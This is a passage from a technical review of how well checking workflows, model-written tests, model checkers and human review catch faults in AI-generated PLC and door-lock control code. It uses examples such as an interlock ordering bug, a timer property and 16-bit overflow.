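| Task succeeded | 873 | 16 |
| Task failed | 289 | 215 |

In 520 of these cases (37.33%), the program failed the task, broke a safety rule, or did both. The initial check confirms only that the program is valid Structured Text, stays within the supported subset, and declares the right inputs and outputs.

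A single pass rate would count the 289 harmless failures and the 215 dangerous ones the same way, so a lock that ignores a valid card would score the same as one that opens for strangers. It would also count the 16 unsafe successes as good results.

Across all the models and workflows that Kim and colleagues tested, the most common symptom of failure was that the program had not properly finished by the deadline. Doubling the deadline fixed only 45 of the 2,429 cases with that symptom, so most of the programs had evidently got stuck or gone wrong earlier, rather than just needing more time.

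The scoring seems sound. Kim and colleagues wrote 542 deliberately faulty programs, and the benchmark detected the intended fault in every one under at least one condition. But they have not compared the simulator with real equipment, and the simulator doesn't model contact forces or bending parts.

### Why four checking workflows brought no consistent gain

Several research groups have built workflows that check a program and return any errors to the model. *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) combined a compiler with a model checker, a tool that searches a program's reachable states for one that breaks a rule, and reported that the success rate rose from 47% to 72%. *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) divided the work among several AI agents and checked the code against formal properties, precisely stated rules that a model also writes. *AutoPLC* (2024) describes a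 workflow that looks up similar programs and uses error messages from a PLC vendor's compiler.

*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the four, also runs the program. The model sets the program's inputs, reads its outputs and repairs any mismatch. Whenever the model edits the code, the workflow discards all earlier check results, so a pass always applies to the current version.

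Kim and colleagues adapted all four to PLCWorld and ran them with GPT-5.5:

| Workflow | What its own checks examine | Task success | Failure or violation after the initial check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 61.1% | 39.2% |
| LLM4PLC | Whether the program compiles, and a formal version of the plan | 57.9% | 44.3% |
| Agents4PLC | Whether the program compiles and satisfies generated properties | 52.9% | 48.8% |
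| AutoPLC | Whether the program compiles | 63.0% | 40.7% |
| SemaPLC | Whether the program compiles and responds correctly to test inputs | 55.4% | 45.5% |

No workflow clearly helped. AutoPLC's lead over GPT-5.5 alone is well within the margin of error. Agents4PLC and SemaPLC did worse than the average of three runs without a workflow, by slightly more than that margin, so they may have made results worse.

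Most of the checks couldn't detect failures involving the equipment. AutoPLC's final programs compiled for 94 of the 100 tasks, yet 179 of the 452 cases with those programs ended in failure or a violation. LLM4PLC ran its model checker on a plan that the language model had written, and the finished program could differ from that plan. SemaPLC ran the code, but the language model chose the inputs. No simulated gripper or lift responded to the outputs, so the inputs could include sensor readings that the real equipment would never produce.

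Many of the formal checks also didn't finish. With a time limit of two minutes, LLM4PLC's checker accepted the plan for one task and timed out on 63. Agents4PLC's checker confirmed the properties for 11 tasks and timed out on 69. Timers may be a particular problem, and a lock that opens for five seconds needs one. Tu and colleagues ran a similar checker on 32 programs containing a common type of timer, and it neither proved nor disproved any of their 174 properties.

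Agents4PLC's verdicts were also a poor guide to whether a program would succeed. Programs that satisfied their properties succeeded in 37 of 40 cases, and programs that still violated a property after the last attempt succeeded in 49 of 53, both about 92%. The two groups contain different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but a useful check should have separated good programs from bad ones better.

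These results don't refute the original papers. Kim and colleagues had to rebuild Agents4PLC partly from its description, and they ran LLM4PLC without the engineer who would normally give feedback. The original papers also measured success differently. According to *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026), existing work has mainly measured compilation and formal verification.

Tu and colleagues did measure what happened when the programs ran. On 65 tasks from industrial projects, adding runtime tests raised one model's average agreement with the correct outputs from 43.7 to 54.1 out of 100. In one example, a refinery controller had to use a flow setting of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a sensor failed, with the sensor failure taking priority. An early version of the program compiled but used 2,500 in both situations. The runtime test revealed the error, and the model corrected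 it.

### A sensor that the program and its checks both misread

One program from the Agents4PLC workflow passed its generated checks but did nothing. A gripper was holding a workpiece, and the program had to release it onto a receiver that was ready. Input X22 turned on once the receiver had the workpiece. GPT-5.5 wrote the program as if X22 meant the receiver was ready, so the program waited for X22 before opening the gripper.

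The program waited for X22 to turn on before opening the gripper, but X22 turns on only after the gripper opens and the workpiece reaches the receiver. Under all three test conditions, the gripper stayed closed for all 1,600 scans.

The formal properties contained the same mistake. One made X22 a condition for opening the gripper, and another required X22 to be on whenever the program opened the gripper before completion, and the program satisfied both. The workflow generated the properties without access to the code, but the same model wrote both the code and the properties from the same description and misread it each time.

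The model checker could have caught the problem if it had a description of how the equipment behaved. Without one, it allowed every input to take any value at any time. It therefore accepted a sequence in which X22 turns on by itself and the gripper then opens.

This failure broke no safety rule because nothing moved. Kim and colleagues don't estimate how often such shared errors occur. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that SemaPLC's code and tests can also share a misreading.

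A lock could be dangerous if its program and test share a misreading. Suppose a switch on the outer door of a two-door entrance turns on when the door is open, but a model takes "on" to mean closed. Its program would unlock the inner door only while the outer door was open. If the same model wrote the test, it might turn the switch on, expect the inner door to unlock, and report a pass. A person would find the mistake in seconds by holding the real outer door open and trying the inner one.

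### Comparing outputs after every scan

In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare each model-written program in CycleBench with a correct reference program, without simulating any equipment. Two PLC engineers reviewed the references and descriptions for all 301 tasks. The model sees the description and the list of inputs and outputs, but not the reference.

The benchmark then runs both programs with the same inputs and the same simulated clock, and compares every output after every scan. Any difference counts as a failure. The median task has two inputs, two outputs and 29 lines of reference code, which makes it closer to a lock program than PLCWorld's hard tasks are.

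Eight models attempted every task in four ways: directly, and with adapted versions of LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC and AutoPLC. Of the 9,632 outcomes, 83.99% compiled and 72.07% passed. GPT-5.5 working directly did better, with 96.68% compiling and 84.39% passing, but the gap between the two rates was still about 12 percentage points.

When the models worked directly, their pass rate fell from 87.17% for references of at most 20 lines to 48.61% for those with more than 80.

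Chen, Hu and colleagues examined 157 failures in which a program written by one of five models compiled, ran to the end and produced a wrong output. The most common cause was updating an output incorrectly, in 43 cases. Another 35 involved arithmetic or boundary values, and 25 involved timing or the order in which the program called its parts.

One of the failures came from a shift register, a row of outputs in which each takes its neighbour's value at every step. The reference program updates the last output first. GPT-4o's program updated the first output first, which copied the new value into every output in a single step. When the outputs were 1111 and the new value was 0, they should have become 0111 but became 0000. Two scans later, a reset made the two programs' outputs match again.

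Somebody who checked the outputs only after that reset would have seen nothing wrong. To measure how often this happens, the researchers went back to the recordings of the 157 failures and looked at fewer scans:

| Scans checked | Failures missed, out of 157 |
|---|---|
| Every second scan | 11 |
| Every fifth scan | 34 |
| Every tenth scan | 47 |
| Last scan only | 98 |

The checks in every row except the last also included the first and last scan of each test sequence. Checking every fifth scan missed between 19 and 44 failures, depending on which scan the count started from. In 144 of the 157 cases, the outputs went wrong and then became correct again within the same sequence.

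The comparison is strict, so the 12-point gap overstates how many programs would cause trouble. In one failure, a motion-activated light came on one scan late, a delay nobody would notice in a corridor, because the program started its timer before reading the sensor.

Checking every scan also can't reveal a fault that the test inputs never trigger. In *Trace2ST*, Chang and Khan (2026) gave the model Claude recordings of the inputs and outputs of 47 PLC programs and had it reconstruct the programs. For 43 programs, the reconstruction matched the recording on every scan. With inputs chosen to trigger rarely used behaviour, the outputs matched on only 83.2% of scans on average, and the match rate for one pulse generator fell from 100% to 13%. Claude had to guess at behaviour missing from the recordings, which is harder than programming from a description, but the 43 perfect matches would still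 have been misleading as a test result.

### What a model's own tests add

Chen, Hu and colleagues also built CycleGen, a workflow in which a model writes tests for its own code. The model writes the tests first, in a separate conversation, then writes five versions of the program without seeing the tests. CycleGen has the model repair versions that don't compile, runs the tests and selects the version that does best. The reference programs stay hidden throughout.

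| Method | Tasks passed | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 74.63% | 1,929 |
| Five versions, choosing the first that compiles | 79.94% | 9,740 |
| The same, with repair of compilation errors | 81.69% | 11,922 |
| The same, with selection by the model's own tests | 83.31% | 18,197 |

The tests added 1.62 percentage points and accounted for about a third of the tokens. They turned 49 failures into passes and ten passes into failures. Most of CycleGen's improvement came from having more versions that compiled.

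The tests themselves were often wrong. In a pilot with 24 tasks, the researchers ran 138 test sets on the correct reference programs, and only 75 accepted the reference in every scored case. The other 63 would have reported a fault in a correct program. The researchers then inserted small faults into the references, such as a changed comparison. Test sets that had accepted the correct version caught the fault in 99 of 135 trials.

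The tests are therefore useful for choosing among several versions but much less useful for deciding whether a lock is ready to install. Writing them in a separate conversation prevents the model from fitting the tests to its code, but it can still misunderstand the description in the same way both times, as GPT-5.5 did with X22.

The researchers also ran a reconstructed SemaPLC with GPT-4o on the same tasks. Its own checks accepted 75 programs, 69 of which passed the scan-by-scan comparison, but rejected another 42 that also passed. An engineer using this version could have trusted its acceptances fairly well, but had very little reason to trust its rejections.

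### Two doors and two assignments

An ordering mistake like the one in the shift register can defeat an interlock. Suppose an entrance has an outer door A and an inner door B, and the program must never unlock both at the same time. Like the single example door, each has a magnetic lock, a relay, and a separately wired exit button and fire alarm.

`RequestA` is on for five seconds after a valid request at door A, and `RequestB` works the same way for door B. If both are on, door A has priority. A model might write:

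```
ReleaseB := RequestB AND NOT ReleaseA;
ReleaseA := RequestA;
```

This looks right, because the first line refuses to unlock door B while door A is unlocked. But a PLC executes the lines in order. When it reaches the first line, `ReleaseA` still has its value from the previous scan. If both requests arrive together, both doors unlock for one scan:

| Scan | Requests | Lines as written | Lines swapped |
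|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Both locked | Both locked |
| 2 | A and B | Both unlocked | Only A unlocked |
| 3 | A and B | Only A unlocked | Only A unlocked |

Two people will rarely make requests within the same 20-millisecond scan. But if the program pauses to write its log, both requests could be waiting when it resumes. The fault also occurs whenever somebody requests door A while door B is unlocked, because door B then stays unlocked for one scan too long.

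A tester who uses one door at a time would never trigger the fault. A test that triggered it but checked the outputs only on every fifth scan would have a one-in-five chance of detecting the overlap. A check at the end would show door A unlocked and door B locked, as intended.

### When one scan is long enough to matter

The fault's effect depends partly on how the scan time compares with the relay's switching time. Suppose the relay needs 10 milliseconds to open or close its contacts, and both requests arrive together, so door B's relay receives a command that lasts one scan.

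With a 1-millisecond scan, the command ends before the relay can move, and door B stays locked. With a 20-millisecond scan, the relay moves, and the magnet loses its current for roughly 20 milliseconds. That is probably too short for anyone to open the door unless they are already pulling hard on it.

Chang and Khan used a 100-millisecond scan in their experiments. In that time, somebody already pulling on door B might get it moving. Once the steel plate has come away from the magnet, restoring the current won't pull the door shut. A fault lasting a tenth of a second would then leave door B open with door A unlocked.

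An error that lasts a single scan can also matter with a fast relay or a different lock. An electronic switch without moving contacts can respond within a millisecond. Some electric strikes (the part of the frame that holds the latch) stay released after one short pulse until somebody opens the door. The rest of the program can prolong the error too. If another line starts a five-second timer whenever `ReleaseB` turns on, one wrong scan unlocks door B for five seconds.

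Swapping the two lines corrects the outputs, but it doesn't make the entrance safe. If somebody is walking through door B when a request arrives at door A, the swapped program turns off `ReleaseB` and immediately unlocks door A. Both doors can then be open, even though the two commands are never on together. PLCWorld's gripper program had a similar flaw because it raised the lift without checking whether the gripper had closed.

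The program therefore has to know what the doors are doing. In this version, `ALocked` and `BLocked` are inputs that turn on only when the door is closed and a sensor in its magnet confirms that it is holding:

```
ReleaseA := RequestA AND BLocked AND NOT ReleaseB;
ReleaseB := RequestB AND ALocked AND NOT ReleaseA;
```

The first line deliberately uses the previous scan's value of `ReleaseB`. If door B has just received its command but its relay hasn't moved yet, `BLocked` is still on, and without this check door A could unlock too. Door A now has priority only when both requests arrive together. Otherwise, the second person waits until the first door is closed and locked, and may have to make the request again.

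If the wire to one door's sensor breaks, the program treats that door as unlocked and refuses all requests to open the other. That keeps intruders out, and the separately wired exit buttons still let people leave. A language model could also easily misread the sensors, as GPT-5.5 misread X22, so somebody should test the finished program on the real doors. A model checker can search for a scan in which both outputs are on, even if nobody has thought of testing two simultaneous requests.

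## Checking every combination of rules and inputs

A door can also unlock by mistake when every rule does exactly what its owner asked for. Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026), in *SHACR*, describe an apartment with three automation rules:

1. A robot vacuum cleans the apartment on a schedule.
2. When the motion sensor in the entrance hall detects movement, a "presence" flag turns on.
3. When the presence flag turns on during the day, the front door unlocks.

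While the residents are out, the vacuum starts its round and drives through the entrance hall. The motion sensor detects it, the second rule turns on the flag, and the third rule unlocks the apartment door. This is a hypothetical example from the paper.

### Why reading the rules isn't enough

Read separately, the rules look like a cleaning schedule, a presence monitor and a convenience. Someone who reads them together may notice that the flag connects the second rule to the third. The vacuum's route through the hall connects the first rule to the second, but that connection doesn't appear in the text.

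Marghalani and colleagues built a test set of 203 rules in 70 simulated apartments, with 88 of the rules involved in a conflict. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 either the text of the rules or a graph that also records where each device is and what it affects, such as a moving vacuum setting off a motion sensor. For comparison, they rebuilt an older method that checks only for contradictory commands to the same device.

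| Method | Conflicting rules found, out of 88 | False alarms, out of 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for contradictory commands | 38 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with the text | 42 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with the graph | 70 | 20 |
| The same, with seven worked examples | 79 | 0 |

The result in the last row is probably too optimistic because the examples closely matched the conflicts in the test set. Claude Sonnet 4 also dates from 2025, and a newer model might well predict that a vacuum can trip a motion sensor. It still couldn't determine from the rules whether this vacuum goes through the hall, and the graph helps only if it records that link correctly.

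Some of the false alarms would be dangerous to act on. The older method flagged rules that unlock a door when there is smoke, because they contradict rules that lock it when everybody is away. An owner who removed this conflict could stop the door from unlocking in a fire.

### Home automations written by models

The SHACR rules came from public repositories and the documentation of two smart-home platforms, and the paper doesn't attribute any of them to a model. They show how rules can combine, but not how often models write rules that combine badly.

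There is little evidence about model-written automations. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) describes IoTGPT, a system that turns plain-language requests into automations. In the prototype, the user must review each automation for unsafe or invented commands, and the paper leaves automatic safety checks to future work. A user who reviewed "unlock the door when someone is present" would see the same harmless-looking text as the residents in the SHACR example.

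CEPRO's *AI-Generated Code Seen as Posing Several Risks to Smart Home Systems* (2026), a trade-press article, warns about AI-written add-ons for home platforms. Its one real case is Huntarr, a tool for managing self-hosted apps, which gave out stored keys to callers who hadn't logged in. The smart-home examples are hypothetical, such as an add-on that drains a sensor's battery by reading it too often. Neither source measures how often model-written rules interact dangerously, but the risk is easy to see because a model asked for one new rule may know nothing about the others.

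### Knox and written safety clauses

The vacuum example is easier to catch if somebody has written down what must always be true. Menezes, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *Knox*, describe a tool that checks a home's routines against such statements, called safety clauses, before any routine runs. A routine here is a list of commands that a central hub sends to devices, and several routines can run at once. For an entrance with two doors, an owner could write:

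```
Clause:     doorA == LOCKED OR doorB == LOCKED
Routine 1:  doorB = LOCKED;  doorA = UNLOCKED
Routine 2:  doorA = LOCKED;  doorB = UNLOCKED
```

Each routine is safe by itself, because it locks one door before it unlocks the other. If both start together, the hub can mix their four commands in six different orders, and four of those leave both doors unlocked.

Trying every order of commands soon becomes impossible, since seven routines with seven commands each have about 7 × 10³⁶ orders. Knox instead uses "cuts", which record only how many commands each routine has completed. The same seven routines have 8⁷ cuts, or about two million.

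At each cut, Knox compares the last value each routine set for each device in the clause. If the values match, Knox uses that value. If they differ, or if no routine has set the device, Knox assumes whichever value is worse for the clause. After both routines above have finished, their values differ for both doors, so Knox assumes that both are unlocked and reports a violation.

Knox always makes the pessimistic assumption, so it never misses a violation within its description of the home, but it occasionally raises a false alarm. When Menezes and colleagues compared it with an exhaustive search on small sets of routines, just under 4% of its reports were false in the worst case. Knox checked 500 routines in about a quarter of a second, while an older tool, TapChecker, took 69 seconds.

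The guarantee assumes that the hub and devices never fail, that routines contain no conditions, that any routine can start at any time, and that only a command can change a device's state. A vacuum that trips a motion sensor breaks the last assumption. Given the clause "if everyone is away, the front door is locked", Knox would still flag the unlocking routine, which would be useful. But it would flag the same routine in a home with no vacuum, so the warning wouldn't lead the owner to the cause.

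Knox's clauses also can't refer to time, so a five-second limit on a door release needs a different kind of check.

### A property for the example door

A model checker can handle such a limit by counting scans. A suitable property for the example door is:

*The relay is on only if a valid code, an authenticated command or an exit request arrived in the last five seconds.*

The exit request covers doors with an inside sensor that releases the lock through the controller, unlike the example door's separately wired exit button.

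With a 20-millisecond scan, five seconds is 250 scans. In the program below, `Request` is on for one scan when any of the three requests arrives, and `Left` counts the scans that remain before the door locks. The second half, which is used only for the check, counts the scans since the last request and states the property.

```
IF Request THEN Left := 250;
ELSIF Left > 0 THEN Left := Left - 1;
END_IF;
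Relay := Left > 0;

(* for the check only *)
IF Request THEN Since := 0;
ELSIF Since < 250 THEN Since := Since + 1;
END_IF;
ASSERT(NOT Relay OR Since < 250);
```

At start-up, `Left` is 0 and `Since` is 250, meaning that no recent request exists.

### Bounded checking

Suppose the owner asks a model to keep the lock released while people are still walking through. The model changes the first line:

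```
IF Request OR (DoorOpen AND Left > 0) THEN Left := 250;
```

A bounded check looks for a violation within a fixed number of scans:

1. The checker copies the program once for each scan and passes the variables from each copy to the next.
2. It leaves `Request` and `DoorOpen` undecided in every copy.
3. It gives the result to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of conditions or proves that there are none. Here, the solver looks for inputs that make the property false in some copy.

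Two on/off inputs over 251 scans allow 4²⁵¹ different sequences. The solver doesn't try them one by one, but reasons about the conditions they have in common. If it finds a sequence that breaks the property, that sequence is a counterexample:

| Scan | Request | Door | `Left` | `Since` | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Closed | 250 | 0 | On |
| 2 | No | Closed | 249 | 1 | On |
| 250 | No | Closed | 1 | 249 | On |
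| 251 | No | Open | 250 | 250 | On, violation |

If someone is still in the doorway when the five seconds run out, the timer restarts. The owner may have wanted this, in which case the property needs to change. Worse, if the wire to the door switch breaks and the program reads this as an open door, the same line keeps the door unlocked after the next valid code until somebody repairs the wire.

The shortest violation takes 251 scans, so a check of the first 250 would have found nothing wrong. A bounded check can find faults, but a clean result rules them out only for the scans checked.

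### Proving it for every scan

A method called k-induction can cover all future scans. It has two parts:

1. **Base case:** no violation occurs in the first *k* scans after start-up.
2. **Inductive step:** after any *k* consecutive scans without a violation, the next scan has no violation either.

If both hold, a violation can never occur, because there is no scan in which the first one could happen.

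The inductive step can fail on a correct program because it starts from any values of the variables, including ones the program can never produce. Take the original program, which is correct, with *k* = 1. Suppose `Left` is 200 and `Since` is 249. The relay is on and the last request is recent enough, so the property holds. One scan later, `Left` is 199 and `Since` is 250, so the property fails, and so does the inductive step.

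The program can't reach that state because `Left` and `Since` always add up to 250. They start at 0 and 250, and a request sets them to 250 and 0. Otherwise, either `Left` falls by one and `Since` rises by one, or both stay the same. Once the checker has proved that the sum is always 250, the rest of the proof is easy, because the relay is on only when `Left` is above 0, which means `Since` is below 250.

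With the faulty line, both variables reach 250 in scan 251, so the extra property fails. If neither the checker nor the engineer finds a helpful property like this, the checker may return "unknown" even for a correct program.

### ESBMC-PLC+ and its 18 programs

*ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) applies both methods to PLC programs. It extends ESBMC, an open-source model checker, to read Structured Text and ladder diagrams, which look like drawings of relay circuits. The tool gave the expected verdict on all 18 test programs, which include controllers for a lift, a bottle-filling machine and traffic lights. None of them controls a lock, and only one is in Structured Text, the language that models used in PLCWorld.

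Timers may have contributed to the many timeouts in PLCWorld's checking workflows, so ESBMC-PLC+'s speed on programs with timers is encouraging. On programs with two timer variables, it took less than 0.2 seconds, while another checker, nuXmv, took 85 to 107 seconds. With eight timer variables, ESBMC-PLC+ still finished in less than 0.2 seconds, while nuXmv reached its two-minute limit.

The Structured Text program runs motor A for two seconds, then stops it and starts motor B. ESBMC-PLC+ proved that the motors never run together, but found a violation of a second property, which forbids B from running while A is off. Dantas and colleagues call this violation a real safety defect. However, the two properties together forbid B from running at all, so the fault seems to be in the second property. The counterexample also takes only two scans, whereas two seconds would be 200 scans at the tool's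 default setting, so the check may not have represented the timer correctly.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. An earlier version of the tool left the timers out of a traffic-light program, so the orange light never came on in the version being checked, and every safety property about that light held automatically. A lock program that never turns on the relay would also pass the example door's property. An engineer can guard against this by also using the checker to find a sequence of inputs that turns the relay on.

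### From the verified program to the board

A proof can also be wrong for the board that runs the program. Many checkers treat whole numbers as unlimited or as 32 bits wide, but an Arduino Uno R3 uses 16 bits for an ordinary `int`. *ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) shows the effect on a tank alarm that should sound at 80% full. The program multiplies the sensor reading by 100 and divides by the maximum reading, 1,023. At a reading of 898, the tank is about 88% full, but the product, 89,800, doesn't fit in 16 bits and becomes 24,264. The program therefore calculates 23%, and the alarm stays silent. The checker proved the alarm correct for a 32-bit board but found this fault for a 16-bit one.

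Changing only the number size causes a different problem. The researchers checked 123 programs by other people for 16-bit overflow, and the checker flagged 54. All 54 were false alarms, typically because the checker had tried a sensor reading such as −32,764, which the hardware can't produce. ESBMC-Arduino therefore limits each whole-number input to the range of the board's sensor circuit, 0 to 1,023 on an Uno:

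| Verdict on the 123 programs | Without input limits | With input limits |
|---|---|---|
| Proved free of overflow | 32 | 32 |
| Unknown | 37 | 91 |
| Flagged as unsafe | 54 | 0 |

The 54 programs moved to "unknown" rather than "proved", mostly because the inductive step failed on their internal counters and loops. A second checker, CBMC, reproduced all 54 false alarms, and the same limits removed them, although CBMC checked only a bounded number of steps. The researchers didn't run any of the programs on physical boards.

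Overflow of this kind was rare in the surveyed programs, but lock code may be more exposed. Multiplying a reading of up to 1,023 by 33 or more can overflow a signed 16-bit integer, and a program that converts seconds to milliseconds multiplies by 1,000.

The input limits could also hide a fault in a lock, so they have to match the source of each input. An opening time that arrives over the network isn't restricted to 0 to 1,023 as a sensor reading is. If the checker used that range, it would never try −1, the value that left the example door unlocked for seven weeks.

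ESBMC-Arduino reads PLC programs, not the C++ sketches that most hobbyists write. CBMC and Frama-C can run similar checks on C code, but somebody has to enter the input limits by hand.

### When the checker gets the program wrong

A model checker first translates the PLC program into its own internal form, and a mistake in that translation can make its verdict wrong. To look for such mistakes, *K-ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) provides a separate description of the ladder language that can run programs scan by scan. The researchers compared the description's timers and counters with the code that OpenPLC, a widely used open-source PLC system, executes. This comparison caught errors in their own early versions, including timers that finished one scan too soon.

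They then ran 13 programs through both K-ESBMC and ESBMC. The two tools gave the same verdict on ten. On the other three, the verdicts differed because of how ESBMC handles timers, and OpenPLC's behaviour supported K-ESBMC's verdicts.

One of the three was a staircase light. A motion sensor turns it on, and an off-delay timer keeps it on for a while after the person has gone. The stated property allowed the light to be on only while the sensor detected someone or a button setting was on, so the program violated it. ESBMC printed a warning, skipped the timer and reported the program safe.

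A light that stays on is harmless, and the delay was presumably intentional, but the same kind of timer could keep a door unlocked for five seconds after a request. If the checker skipped that timer, the relay would never turn on in the translated program, and the door property would pass whatever the real program did. ESBMC-PLC+ adds support for timers in this position, so it may avoid this error. Users of such a tool should still treat a warning about an unsupported part as a failed check.

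The other two disagreements involved versions of a traffic-light program. ESBMC let the timers' outputs take any value, so it reported a conflict that real timers would never produce, with all four phases active at once. This shortcut may also account for some of ESBMC-PLC+'s speed advantage, because not tracking timers reduces the computation needed.

### Faults that no property mentions

Even with a perfect translation, the checker checks only the properties somebody has written. Dantas and colleagues made 60 small changes to two programs, such as reversing a contact or removing a condition. Forty of these altered the program's behaviour, but the safety properties supplied with the programs caught only 11 of the 40. They repeated the test on 15 small programs, using properties they had written specifically to observe the part under test. These caught 32 of 73 faults.

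The door property has similar gaps. It covers requirement 2, that no other request opens the door, and the five-second maximum in requirement 1. A program that rejected every valid code would satisfy it, as would one that allowed unlimited guesses at the PIN. The engineer can write further properties to catch those faults. But checking inputs and outputs can't verify requirement 5, which forbids secrets in the program, because the results are the same whether the correct PIN is stored in the program or in settings memory. If a language model writes both the program and the properties, it may also misread a sensor the same way in both, as GPT-5.5 did with the gripper.

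The proof also measures time in scans rather than seconds. On a hobby board whose loop sometimes waits for the network, 250 scans could take a minute, and the door would stay unlocked the whole time. The proof also does not cover a welded relay contact or a relay pin that changes level during a reset, unless the description includes that hardware.

The most important assumption in the example is that the input `Request` is on only after a valid code, an authenticated command or an exit request. If the code that sets `Request` accepts an empty PIN, the proof still holds, but anyone can open the door by pressing Enter.

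## Review and testing before installation

A proof about the relay leaves the keypad code, the wiring and the lock itself unchecked. For the example door, the remaining work could go in this order:

1. Agree on the requirements with the person responsible for fire safety in the building.
2. Have a second person review the code.
3. Scan it for secrets and common faults.
4. Test it on a computer.
5. Test it on the real board with the real lock.
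6. Install it on one door, then on others, and keep a way back to the old version.

Changing a requirement on paper takes minutes, while changing the wiring after installation may mean opening up the door frame.

### Agreeing on the requirements

The person responsible for fire safety needs the example door's table of events but doesn't have to read the code. They also have to decide how long the door stays unlocked after someone presses the exit button, whether the magnet may hold when only the microcontroller loses power, and what to add for the door to meet local exit rules.

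The requirements should include tolerances and define when timing starts. "Opens for five seconds" doesn't specify whether 5.4 seconds is acceptable, or whether the time starts at the last key press or when the magnet releases. Without these details, the generated code and the tests will both be based on guesses.

### People and AI as reviewers

When models write most of a company's code, people may stop reading much of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling the pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written.

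The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |
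| A human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |

A reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment. But by the end, almost a third of the changes had no human reviewer.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. It would be an even weaker measure for locks. The company sells online customer-support software, whose users will complain about many of the faults, but people using a door would not notice that its lock would accept a recording of yesterday's command.

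The study measures how much review takes place, not how many faults reviewers find, and it says the evaluation of automated reviewers is only beginning. Evidence from firmware gives some reason for caution about AI review. In EmbedGym, models often overlooked faults visible in their own test output, and Dolcetti and colleagues found models much better at repairing faults than at detecting them. An AI review of a lock program is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and may find something, but a person has to read the code even if the review finds nothing.

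A simple lock program may have only a few hundred lines, which one person can read in an afternoon. The reviewer should be someone other than the person who requested the code, because the requester may see what they meant to ask for instead of what the program does. Secret scanning, compiler warnings and fuzzing can follow this review.

### Writing tests from the requirements

Testers should start from the requirements and read the code later. Suppose the program counts wrong PINs entered at the keypad but not those sent over the network. A tester who starts with the keypad function will see the limit of five, type five wrong PINs and record a pass. If the tester starts with requirement 4 instead, they have to ask which attempts count, and will probably try the network too.

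Tests based on the code can repeat its faults. If a model programs a door to stay open for 50 seconds instead of five, and then writes a test from that program, the test will require the door to stay open for 50 seconds.

Zhao and colleagues used separate AI agents to write and test EmbedGym's simulated components. One agent wrote the simulation of a component from an approved specification. Another wrote the tests without seeing that code, and a model from a different family reviewed both. The tests themselves still need checking. In a trial with 16 components and 26 programming tasks, the researchers' system made 58 fixes on the first type of board, 52 of them to the task tests. Some tests had accepted constant or outdated outputs, and others had required needlessly exact timing.

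A tester can check a test by breaking the program on purpose. If the test for requirement 4 still passes after the tester removes the PIN limit, it isn't testing the limit.

Reading the code after writing tests from the requirement can suggest extra test cases. For example, if the code stores the opening time in milliseconds as a signed 16-bit number, 33 seconds is worth testing because it exceeds the maximum of 32,767 milliseconds. The requirement alone is unlikely to suggest that value.

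This table gives a starting set of tests for the example door. Wherever possible, the tester should measure the current at the magnet, because the program can report that the door is locked even when no current is reaching the magnet.

| Requirement | Likely fault | Test | Pass condition | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A valid request opens the door for five seconds | The door stays open after the counter returns to zero | Enter valid codes, some with the counter started near its maximum | The current stops for five seconds, within the agreed tolerance, and returns | Two requests at the same moment |
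| 2. No other outside request opens it | The program accepts an old or malformed command | Replay a valid command; send wrong lengths, senders and values | The magnet never loses current | An input that nobody tried |
| 3. Exit button and fire alarm work without the software | The button only sends a signal to the microcontroller | Hold the processor in reset, then operate each one | The door opens at once | A contact that sticks years later |
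| 4. Five wrong codes block the keypad but not the exit | A reset clears the count, or network attempts don't count | Mix keypad and network attempts, reset the controller, then try the right code and the exit button | The code fails for five minutes; the exit works | Another way to enter a PIN, such as a service port |
| 5. No secret in the program | Every unit accepts the same PIN | Try each unit's secrets on another unit; search the compiled file | No secret works on both units, and the search finds none | A password calculated from the serial number |
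| 6. The door stays locked after a reset | The relay pin changes level during start-up | Reset 100 times while recording the magnet's current | The current never drops | A slow rise in voltage after a real power cut |
| 7. Network loss neither opens the door nor disables local codes | The program waits for a connection | Start without a network, enter a valid code, then reconnect | The code works promptly; reconnecting opens nothing | A network that is connected but very slow |
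| 8. The controller logs every opening | Exit-button openings leave no record | Open the door in every possible way and compare the log | One correct entry for each opening | Entries lost once the memory is full |

### What a coding agent can test in emulation

A coding agent, a model that can run tools, can do many of these tests before anybody connects a board. EmbedGym runs the same compiled program that would go onto the microcontroller. It simulates buttons, sensors, a relay, the electrical circuit and network services such as an MQTT broker, and the agent can time each action exactly.

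For the example door, the agent could enter a valid PIN at zero seconds, check that the relay is on at one second, and check that it is off at six. It could also leave an old "open" message on the simulated broker and restart the program. The agent can repeat these tests automatically after every change, which would be tedious for a person.

Changing the inputs during a test can expose faults that don't show under normal conditions. In one EmbedGym task, the program had to read ultraviolet and ordinary light in turn, but it never switched the sensor to ultraviolet. It reported zero ultraviolet, which is normal indoors, so it looked correct. The agent found the fault when it set the simulated ultraviolet level to 1,500 and the reading stayed at zero. A lock program that ignored its door sensor could also look correct while the door was closed.

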